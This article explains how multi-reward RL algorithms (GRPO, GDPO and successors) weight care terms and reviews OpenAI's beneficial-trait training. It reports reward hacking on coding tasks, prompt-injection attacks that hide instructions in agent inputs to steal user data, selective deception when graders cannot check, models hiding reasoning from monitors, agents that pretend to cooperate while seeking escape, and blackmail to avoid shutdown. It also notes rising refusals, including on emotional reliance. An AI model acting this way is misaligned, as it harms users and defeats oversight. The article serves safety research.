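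Results in the paper's appendix suggest that chance may have had a large effect. In one set of runs, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness score instead. One setting used a straight line in place of the logarithm, no extra penalty and τ = −3, which reduces the formula to r + 3. Adding 3 to every answer's score can't change which answer is best. Yet the model trained this way beat the plain sum by 75 per cent to 25 on harmlessness and 52 to 48 on helpfulness, the same margins as the recommended transformation. With 5 added instead of 3, the model won 47 per cent on harmlessness and 57 per cent on helpfulness. Differences this large between equivalent rewards must come from the training process, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of whether the shape of the reward helped.

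## Training on several rewards at once: how normalisation changes their weight

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them together, though OpenAI multiplied them for GPT-5. They choose a weight for each reward, but the training algorithm then rescales the scores. This rescaling, called normalisation, can change how much each reward counts, so a care term may lose most of its influence or gain far more than its designer intended.

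### How GRPO works

Older algorithms trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, GRPO saves memory by comparing the model's answers with one another instead. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward function scores each answer.
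3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger change, up to a cap.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their average. If four answers score 10, 6, 6 and 2, the average is 6, the standard deviation is 3.27 and the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

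Scores of 100, 60, 60 and 20 would give the same advantages, because only an answer's score relative to the others in its group matters. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A care term therefore has no effect on a prompt whose answers are all equally harmful.

### Adding the rewards first

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add up each answer's rewards and then normalise the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, pointed out that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 1 point. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer has earned both rewards instead of one.

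The GDPO method normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed.

In a group of two answers, adding the rewards before normalising them affects only the size of the update, since the better answer is favoured either way. In larger groups, it also affects how the rewards trade off against each other. Suppose a user asks for a menu for a dinner where one guest is allergic to nuts. The task reward is 3 if the menu fits the user's brief and −3 if it doesn't. The care term is 1 if the menu contains no nuts and 0 if it does.

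| Menu | Task | Care | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the brief, no nuts | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Fits the brief, nuts | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Misses the brief, no nuts | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Misses the brief, nuts | −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

When the algorithm adds first, leaving out the nuts raises the advantage by only about 0.28, while fitting the brief raises it by about 1.7. Training makes the second menu more likely despite the nuts. When the algorithm normalises separately, each reward moves the advantage by 1.73, and training no longer favours that menu. (The last column leaves out the rescaling across the batch, which does not affect the balance between the rewards.)

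A small care term can still break ties when the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising them. If all four menus fit the brief, they get the same task reward, and leaving out the nuts moves the advantage by the full 1.73.

Adding the rewards before normalising them also makes the care weight hard to adjust. In the example, raising it from 1 to 6 increases the effect of care from 0.28 to 1.22 but also reduces the effect of the task from 1.71 to 1.22, because both rewards are divided by the same standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues identified this problem in training that adjusts a penalty's weight automatically, and they too normalise each term before weighting it.

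Another example from Liu and colleagues does not work as they describe. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They state that GDPO's would not be, but the first reward normalises to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so the two cancel when weighted equally. Zero is arguably the right result, because each answer has earned exactly one of two equally important rewards. If one reward has more weight, both methods produce nonzero advantages.

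### More influence than the designer intended

In the menu example, separate normalisation preserves the care term's influence by making care count as much as the task. The designer may have wanted that, or may have given care a range of 0 to 1 and the task a range of −3 to 3 because the task mattered more. To restore the original balance under GDPO, the designer would need to set the care weight to one sixth.

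No single weight restores the balance on every prompt, because GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group, as proved in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026). Care scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90 therefore have the same influence as scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The problem is greatest for continuous scores. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of four answers, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the answers score the same, so the weight varies little.

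Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how serious a harm is. Suppose the second menu is the only harmful one, and its care score is −1 because a guest will dislike a dish. Under GDPO its total advantage is −0.63, and it is still −0.63 if the score is −100 because a guest could die. If the algorithm instead adds the rewards before normalising, the advantage is 0.70 for a score of −1 and −1.50 for a score of −100. GDPO discourages the menu in both cases, which is an improvement for the milder harm, but much of the benefit of grading harms by severity is lost.

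### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the tool-calling test, which used the same reward ranges as the menu example, small Qwen models scored from −3 to 3 on whether they called the right software tools with the right inputs, and earned 1 point for following the required format. On average over five runs, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2 per cent under GRPO to 32.8 per cent, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

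One version of GRPO subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way called tools about as accurately as with ordinary GRPO, but it never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format reward on prompts where all the answers are equally accurate. Without that division, the format reward is worth only 1 point, while the accuracy reward spans 6. A care term on a small scale could likewise have no effect on training.

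In the mathematics test, the models received one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows their accuracy on AIME, a difficult American competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
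| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Liu and colleagues report gains over GRPO of up to 6.3 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.3 for Qwen3. These figures are correct, but all three models were less accurate on these hard problems than before training. The length reward lowered their accuracy, and GDPO made the drop smaller. Accuracy rose on some easier tests. On AMC, another competition, the smallest model's score went from 62.0 per cent to 64.5 with GRPO and 69.0 with GDPO.

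In the coding test, a 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for passing test cases and for brevity. Training with GDPO gave pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on four sets of problems. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO lowered the share of programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points and the share of overlong responses by 2.7 to 4.1 points, compared with GRPO. Separate normalisation seems to help fairly consistently, though not by much.

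*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that GRPO may improve one reward at the expense of the others, and proposed weights based on how much each reward varies. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) proposed the same separate normalisation for image classification in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues, however, that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

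### Easy rewards and gates

Normalisation does not stop a model from learning the easiest reward first. In the mathematics test, the smallest model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 training steps under both algorithms, while its accuracy dropped. Shortening a response is almost always possible and much easier than finding a correct solution to a hard problem.

Lowering the weight of the easy reward did little to change this. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the length reward, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong responses on AIME barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. A designer who halves a weight and sees little effect might wrongly conclude that the reward doesn't matter.

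Liu and colleagues got better results when they gated the length reward, giving it only if the answer was also correct, so the model could no longer get it with a short wrong answer. With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the model's 55.4 per cent before training. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, but this was far below the 85.6 per cent before training. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of responses were too long. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight made responses steadily longer, as expected.

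### Which reward to gate when one of them is care

Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. Care is often the easier reward, because a chatbot can avoid most harm by refusing and a robot can avoid it by standing still. In those cases, their rule would give the care reward only when the task succeeds. This removes the incentive for useless refusals, but it also gives the task priority over care. The table shows the alternatives for the dinner menus, with both rewards worth 1 point.

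| Menu | Plain sum | Care gated on task | Task gated on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the brief, no nuts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fits the brief, nuts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses the brief, no nuts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misses the brief, nuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model can write a menu that fits the brief without nuts, that menu earns the most reward in every column. If it can't, for example because the user insists on pecan pie, the direction of the gate matters. The model earns more by including the nuts when care is gated on the task, and more by leaving them out and disappointing the user when the task is gated on care.

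The task reward should therefore count only if the response meets the care standard when the harm is too serious for any success to excuse. The care reward can depend on task success when care means something like a warm tone, which is worth little in an answer that doesn't help. A care penalty should apply whether or not the task succeeds. If a menu loses a point for nuts only when it fits the brief, a menu that misses the brief can contain nuts without losing a point.

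Gating the task reward on care has two weaknesses. First, the model can still earn an easy point by writing a harmless but useless menu. The designer can prevent this by using care only as the gate and giving no separate reward for it, which for yes-or-no scores is the same as multiplying the two scores. Second, the whole task reward depends on one judgement. A classifier that wrongly flags harmless answers would remove the reward for good work, and the model would learn to avoid whatever the classifier flags. Liu and colleagues tested gates only on length, so we don't yet know how well either arrangement works with care.

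### Weights that follow progress

Several methods from 2026 try to solve the problem of easy rewards by changing the weights during training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observed that separate normalisation enlarges noise once the model has nearly learned a reward. In their example, scores that differ by only 0.05 from the average become advantages of 1.41, about as large as those from a reward the model is still learning. Their stage-aware weights favour rewards whose scores still vary widely relative to their average:

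weight of reward k = n × CVₖ / (sum of all CVs)

Here n is the number of rewards, and CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation divided by the average, both taken over the whole batch.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress more directly. They multiply the designer's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, so that s = 1 means every answer earns the maximum. The number γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the model approaches that maximum.

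They compared these methods on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion model with rewards for correctness and brevity. Accuracy is the average over four tests.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Stage-aware weights | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Stage-aware and saturation-aware weights both clearly beat GDPO on accuracy, although they gave up some brevity. Saturation-aware weights came out 2.5 points ahead of stage-aware ones, but that lead is tentative because each method had only two or three training runs, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.7 points. In He and colleagues' own tool-calling tests, adding stage-aware weights to GDPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points for one model and 1.0 for another. In a coding comparison by Wang and colleagues,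 saturation-aware weights raised the pass rate on three of four problem sets, but they also led to more programs with errors on three of the four.

Lowering the weight of a reward that the model has nearly mastered makes sense for length, since a response slightly over the limit does little damage, but it is more worrying for care. Suppose 95 per cent of answers are harmless, half complete the task, and both rewards are 0 or 1 with equal weights. Care's share of the total weight falls from 50 per cent to 19 per cent with stage-aware weights and to 15 per cent with saturation-aware weights. If 99.9 per cent of answers are harmless, the shares fall to about 3 and 1 per cent respectively. The pressure against harm therefore nearly disappears once harm is rare, even if the remaining cases are the worst ones. The weight recovers if harm becomes more common again, but some of the damage may be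 done by then.

Saturation-aware weights can also make training encourage an answer it would otherwise discourage, and Wang and colleagues derive the exact value of γ at which this happens. The menu with a single harmful dish had an advantage of 0.87 from the task and −1.5 from care, for a total of −0.63. With the weights for a model that is harmless 95 per cent of the time, the total becomes 0.59 × 0.87 − 0.11 × 1.5, or about 0.35, so training would make the harmful menu more likely. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that an objective will stay satisfied.

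Stage-aware weights also have a problem with negative scores. The coefficient of variation needs a positive average, so He and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible score from every score. Suppose care scores are 0 and −1, equally often. If −1 is the lowest possible score, the coefficient is 1. If the designer extends the scale to −100 to allow for disasters that never occur in training, the coefficient for the same answers falls to 0.005, which almost removes the care term. He and colleagues acknowledge that large negative limits shrink the coefficient, and suggest other ways of handling learned rewards.

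A designer who never wants the task to outrank care could give care fixed priority. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines a primary and an auxiliary reward so that an answer below the group average on the primary reward can never rank above one that exceeds that average. With care as the primary reward, a menu with nuts could not rank above one without, however well it did the task. The method still compares answers only within the group, so if all of them are harmful, it favours the least harmful ones.

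### Rewards that rise and fall together

Gates create another complication because they make rewards rise and fall together. When Olaleye and colleagues gated three other rewards on accuracy, the rewards overlapped heavily, so much of what they measured was counted several times. They tried to correct this by removing the overlap before applying the weights, which is called whitening. With three or four rewards, the model earned nearly 4 per cent more reward in training with whitening than with GDPO, but it was no more accurate on new problems.

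Whitening can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is the larger, the lighter reward ends up with a negative weight if the correlation between them exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics test where correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because whitening was training the model to get the format wrong. If the reward with the smaller weight were a care term that usually correlated with task success, whitening would train the model to be less careful. This seems reason enough not to use it with a lightly weighted care term.

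*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) handles correlation more cautiously. It adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the menu example, task and care are uncorrelated, so the sum is 2 and the divisor is 1.41. Care then moves the advantage by 0.71 and the task moves it by 4.24. The ratio is still one to six, as with GRPO, because the method changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt, not how the rewards compare within it. CorrGRPO therefore doesn't increase the relative weight of a care term that is on a small scale.

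CorrGRPO may even weaken a care term. If all four menus fit the brief, only care varies, so the divisor is 1 and leaving out the nuts changes the advantage by 1. With GRPO, prompts like this, where care breaks the tie, had about as much effect as prompts where the task reward varied, but with CorrGRPO they have less than a quarter as much.

### Two tests closer to care

Most of these experiments used rewards for format, length or working code. A missing tag harms nobody, so the results show how the algorithms balance rewards but not how they handle a real conflict between a task and someone's welfare, although two of the studies came closer to testing this.

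In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on two learned rewards, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness. The table shows scores averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Model | Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GD²PO, strict version | 5.27 | 6.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 4.87 | 5.98 |
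| Qwen2.5-7B | GDPO | 5.06 | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GD²PO, strict version | 5.16 | 6.24 |

Separate normalisation improved both scores for Qwen but slightly lowered harmlessness for Llama, so it doesn't automatically favour care. The differences are small, and the scores come from the same reward models used in training, so the gains may not reflect less harm.

The strict version of GD²PO ignores every answer that scores above average on one reward and below average on the other. Such answers mostly disappeared during training on tool calling but persisted throughout training on usefulness and harmlessness. Ignoring them improved the average scores, but they include useful answers that harm somebody. The strict version makes these less likely only indirectly, by encouraging answers that score well on both rewards.

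Hu and colleagues ran the other test, on the security of agents that use tools such as email. An attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads, for example to send the user's data elsewhere. The agent earned 1 point for completing the user's task and 1 point if the attack failed. The security reward is a care term, since a successful attack usually harms the user. Hu and colleagues trained the agents in a simulated environment called AgentDojo and also tested them on InjecAgent, a set of attacks the agents had not trained on.

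| Model | Training | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 14.6% | 3.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 66.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CorrGRPO | 84.4% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.5% | 11.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 80.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CorrGRPO | 83.1% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
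| Qwen3-8B | None | 32.3% | 19.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 77.2% | 2.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | CorrGRPO | 75.1% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

Hu and colleagues found that training on both rewards made every agent much better at its task and much harder to attack, whichever algorithm they used. In AgentDojo, slightly more attacks succeeded with CorrGRPO than with GRPO for two of the three models. But on the unfamiliar attacks, which better indicate how an agent would behave in use, fewer succeeded with CorrGRPO for all three models.

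On a third set of tests, Agent Security Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed fewer tasks after training. Without any attack, it completed 64.8 per cent before training, 30.0 per cent after GRPO and 59.8 per cent after CorrGRPO. An agent can thus become more useful in its training environment and much less useful elsewhere. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in the security tests. Both of their rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and had equal weights, so the tests do not show what happens to a care term on a much smaller scale than the task reward.

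## OpenAI's beneficial-trait training: care rewards on five per cent of the data

A designer who adds, multiplies or gates two rewards has to decide how they compare within a single answer. Scoring some training examples for the task and others for care avoids that decision. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in June 2026. They trained a language model with ordinary reinforcement learning on 95 per cent of the data. The other 5 per cent was invented conversations, which they rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human welfare.

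### Fifteen traits in invented conversations

A language model wrote each conversation from a description of a trait and a description of a setting, such as medicine, law or engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues steered the model towards hard cases, with competing interests or uncertain facts, where neither a refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation has its own scoring criteria, which list what a good answer does and which mistakes it avoids.

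In one example, important visitors are due at a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants the status lights on its robots to look brighter. This takes a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are busy. The criteria favour the least risky plan that works. If the plan includes an update, it should cover only a few charging robots, set conditions for stopping and state the remaining risk plainly. A plan to update every robot at once would score poorly, even though it would give the director brighter lights.

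In a shorter post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues list concern for human welfare among the traits. The closest match in the paper's full list of fifteen is "human-protective helpfulness", which means solving the task in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity. Two other traits, protecting whoever has less power in a situation and planning for what could go wrong, also deal with welfare fairly directly. Truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) protect people less directly. "Dense usefulness", or packing practical value into a short answer, is part of doing the task well. The reward is therefore only partly a care term. If the fifteen traits had equal shares of the five per cent, human-protective helpfulness would account for about one training example in 300.

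### What separate examples avoid, and what they leave out

When care and task rewards apply to separate examples, an algorithm such as GRPO normalises care scores only against other care scores, so the care term keeps its influence even if its scores span a small range. The designer doesn't need to decide how much a safe answer should count relative to a correct proof. A faulty care score also can't cancel the reward for good work on an ordinary task, as it can when the task reward is gated on care.

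The share of the data still acts as a kind of weight, as it did in Meta's experiment with heart reactions.

A more serious drawback is that the other 95 per cent of the data does not reward care. Suppose the cleaning robot trains in 100 rooms. In 95 of them it receives only its task reward, which is 4 points for the straight path through the vase and 2 for the detour. In the other five it receives only a care reward, which is 1 point if the vase survives.

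| Policy | 95 ordinary rooms | 5 care-scored rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| Always take the detour | 190 | 5 | 195 |
| Take the detour only in care-scored rooms | 380 | 5 | 385 |

The best policy is to spare the vase only in the rooms where care is scored. Raising the care reward to 100 points per room doesn't change this, because a robot that follows that policy then earns 880 points, while one that spares the vase in every room earns 690. If the robot can't tell the rooms apart, it must take the same route in all of them, and the detour earns more only if the care reward is above 38 points per scored room.

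Language models face this conflict less often than the robot does, since most mathematics and coding problems offer no chance to hurt anyone. But some offer a chance to cheat, and the ordinary reward may favour cheating. Whether a model behaves well on those problems depends on how far it generalises the lessons of the 5 per cent to situations the care reward never covered.

### Why good conduct might generalise

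Jagadeesh and colleagues had reason to expect good conduct to generalise, because earlier researchers had found that bad conduct does. Models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, began to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A common explanation is that a language model learns many characters from human writing and later training selects among them. On this view, a reward for insecure code favours a generally malicious character, so a reward for honest medical advice should favour a generally honest one.

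To look for such shared tendencies, the researchers compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of alignment, covering deception, cheating, flattery and similar faults. If one underlying character drove all these behaviours, a model that ranked high on one test would usually rank high on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Unrelated tests would almost always average between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests are related, but only weakly. Adjusting for the models' general ability lowered the correlation to 0.063.

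### Results against an equal-compute baseline

The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations about seven of the fifteen traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The trait-trained model scored higher on all seven, including protection of the less powerful party (0.724 versus 0.499) and planning for what could go wrong (0.576 versus 0.372). Human-protective helpfulness, the trait closest to care, was not among the seven, so these scores don't measure it directly.

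Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 tests that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built for different purposes. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The paper does not identify the three losses.

Several of these tests come close to measuring care for the user. The model's scores on two tests of mental health support rose from 0.385 to 0.479 and from 0.463 to 0.519. In one health conversation, a user planned to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, that week while home alone, and wanted calming films rather than a doctor. The baseline model recommended films, an answer that a user might well have given a thumbs-up. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the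 user to see a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely. It then suggested films for someone already on a supervised plan.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The 16 of the 53 tests that used material from real ChatGPT traffic or user reports provide a partial check. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Differences in subject and difficulty could also explain the gap, but the 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide to how much users would benefit.

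The gains could also have come from the conversations rather than the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This is the study's best evidence that the reward mattered, because only the reward changed.

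### Training on health alone, and on everything else

OpenAI trained two further models to test whether rewarding truthfulness in medical conversations does more than improve a model's answers to medical questions. One was trained only on trait conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with 14 significant gains, 1 significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, which give a model an incentive to cheat, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

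The other model received trait conversations on every subject except health and science, and it still improved on the tests of health and mental health. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored some of its answers to these tests against criteria written by doctors.

Both results are strong evidence that the model learned more than rules about particular subjects, but they don't show how general the lesson was. Admitting that a medical claim has no source and admitting that a program doesn't work are both forms of honesty, so the model could have become more candid in every subject without becoming more concerned for anyone. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the training conversations and the tests may share such underlying features, and consider this part of their hypothesis.

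The improvement on coding also depends on how it is measured. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the model trained on all twelve settings misbehaved at almost the same rate as the baseline, 47 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

### The cost to ordinary tasks

Replacing 5 per cent of the ordinary data did not make the model less capable on any of the four measures that Jagadeesh and colleagues report.

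| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software are statistically significant, which is surprising for a model that received less training on ordinary tasks. The error ranges reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so part of the gains could be due to chance in training. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the alignment results, since three models with different trait data all improved.

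The training raised the model's refusal rate from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent on representative everyday conversations, and from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on 20 alignment and health tests. Many of those tests contain requests that a model ought to refuse, but the largest increase was on a test of emotional reliance, where refusals rose from 7 to 40 per cent and the score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000. Refusing is an easy way to avoid encouraging someone to depend on a chatbot, but it may not be the kindest way.

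To see how much the refusals mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of the 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. Most of that average comes from the seven tests that measure the trained traits directly. The mean gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. The gain was close to zero on a test of scheming and on a test of deception in the model's reasoning, so refusals may explain much of the improvement on those two.

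### Resistance to harmful instructions and later training

The trained behaviour was also harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues began the test conversations with instructions to play a bad medical adviser, the trait-trained model's health scores fell about half as far as the baseline's. Instructions to play a careful adviser improved both models by similar amounts, so the training had not made the model generally less responsive to instructions.

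In a second test, OpenAI trained models further on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model became worse at medicine, but its behaviour on other subjects worsened much less than a comparison model's. The comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

### The open replication

OpenAI has not released its training conversations. Samyani and Jozdien (December 2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* and published their code, data and trained models. Their main model was OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-20B. They trained it for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 51,200 answers. They adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

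The main results held up on this model, even though the data and much of the method were new. Trait training improved the model's trait scores in settings it had not trained on, improved its results on other alignment tests, and made it more robust when a prompt told it to play a harmful character.

The results were much weaker with two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien's main suggested explanations are that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and that newer models may have had less room to improve.

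If the newer models already behaved well, the weak results don't count against the method, though they limit its future value. OpenAI's own models partly fit this explanation, since their trait scores rose steadily from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later without this experiment's training. If the conversations were too poor, each new generation of models will need better ones, and the method will be limited by the quality of whatever writes and scores them. A third possible explanation is that OpenAI's models are unusually responsive, since both clear successes so far involve them.

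### Caring behaviour and caring motives

All of these experiments measure behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding caring behaviour produces an agent that cares, in the sense that it would avoid harming people even when the harm would go unnoticed.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that it usually won't. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the world, which an outside observer could see. Almost all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist, as are all the care terms in the earlier cases, including OpenAI's safety score. He objects that an agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. If it sometimes lies undetected and gets more reward as a result, it learns that undetected lying increases its reward. Byrnes expects a capable agent to generalise this lesson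 until it only pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to escape control.

In one conversation from OpenAI's data, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial that the model cited earlier is real. The criteria reward the model for withdrawing the claim and penalise invented citations. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.6, while a convincing fake citation scores 1 if the scorer can't check it and 0 if the scorer can. A model that is always honest averages 0.6. If the scorer can't check one conversation in ten, a model that invents citations only in those conversations averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The reward therefore favours selective dishonesty, for the same reason that it favoured selective care in the cleaning robot.

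Byrnes contrasts this with human social instincts, which can make a person feel bad merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering. He thinks the brain responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to what they see, so looking away doesn't remove the discomfort. An artificial equivalent would need a reward that depends on what happens inside the network. Such a reward is hard to build, and it could have a version of the same problem if the agent learned thoughts that satisfy the reward without the motive behind them.

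Two of OpenAI's results seem to go against his prediction. The trait-trained model cheated and deceived less on tests whose scoring was not used in its training. It also did not become harder to monitor. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a second model read the first one's written reasoning and look for misconduct. They then multiplied the share of misconduct it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. This score should have fallen if the trait-trained model had learned to hide its misconduct, but it rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test of scheming and slightly on two others.

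Neither result is conclusive, because researchers can count only the misconduct they detect. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

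Byrnes's argument also doesn't cover this experiment, because he applies it to language models whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model had learned from a vast body of human writing before its 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the rewards may have strengthened a decent character it already had. A short run that goes well is weak evidence about much longer training, in which an agent has far more opportunities to discover that undetected misconduct is rewarded.

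Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, because a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In a known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The researchers give a language model documents from which it learns that its grader favours one behaviour and some other authority, such as users or the law, favours another. They then look at which one the model tries to satisfy, and whether this changes during reinforcement learning.

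*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication with Olmo 3, an open model, in which reinforcement learning did not make the model favour its grader. So the problem that worries Byrnes does not appear in every model trained this way. Running the same test on a trait-trained model, with a grader that rewards flattery and users who need the truth, would reveal more about the model's motives than another benchmark of good behaviour.

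### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's results from 2026 give reasons for both hope and doubt about generalisation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic found in 2025, in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same name, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test.

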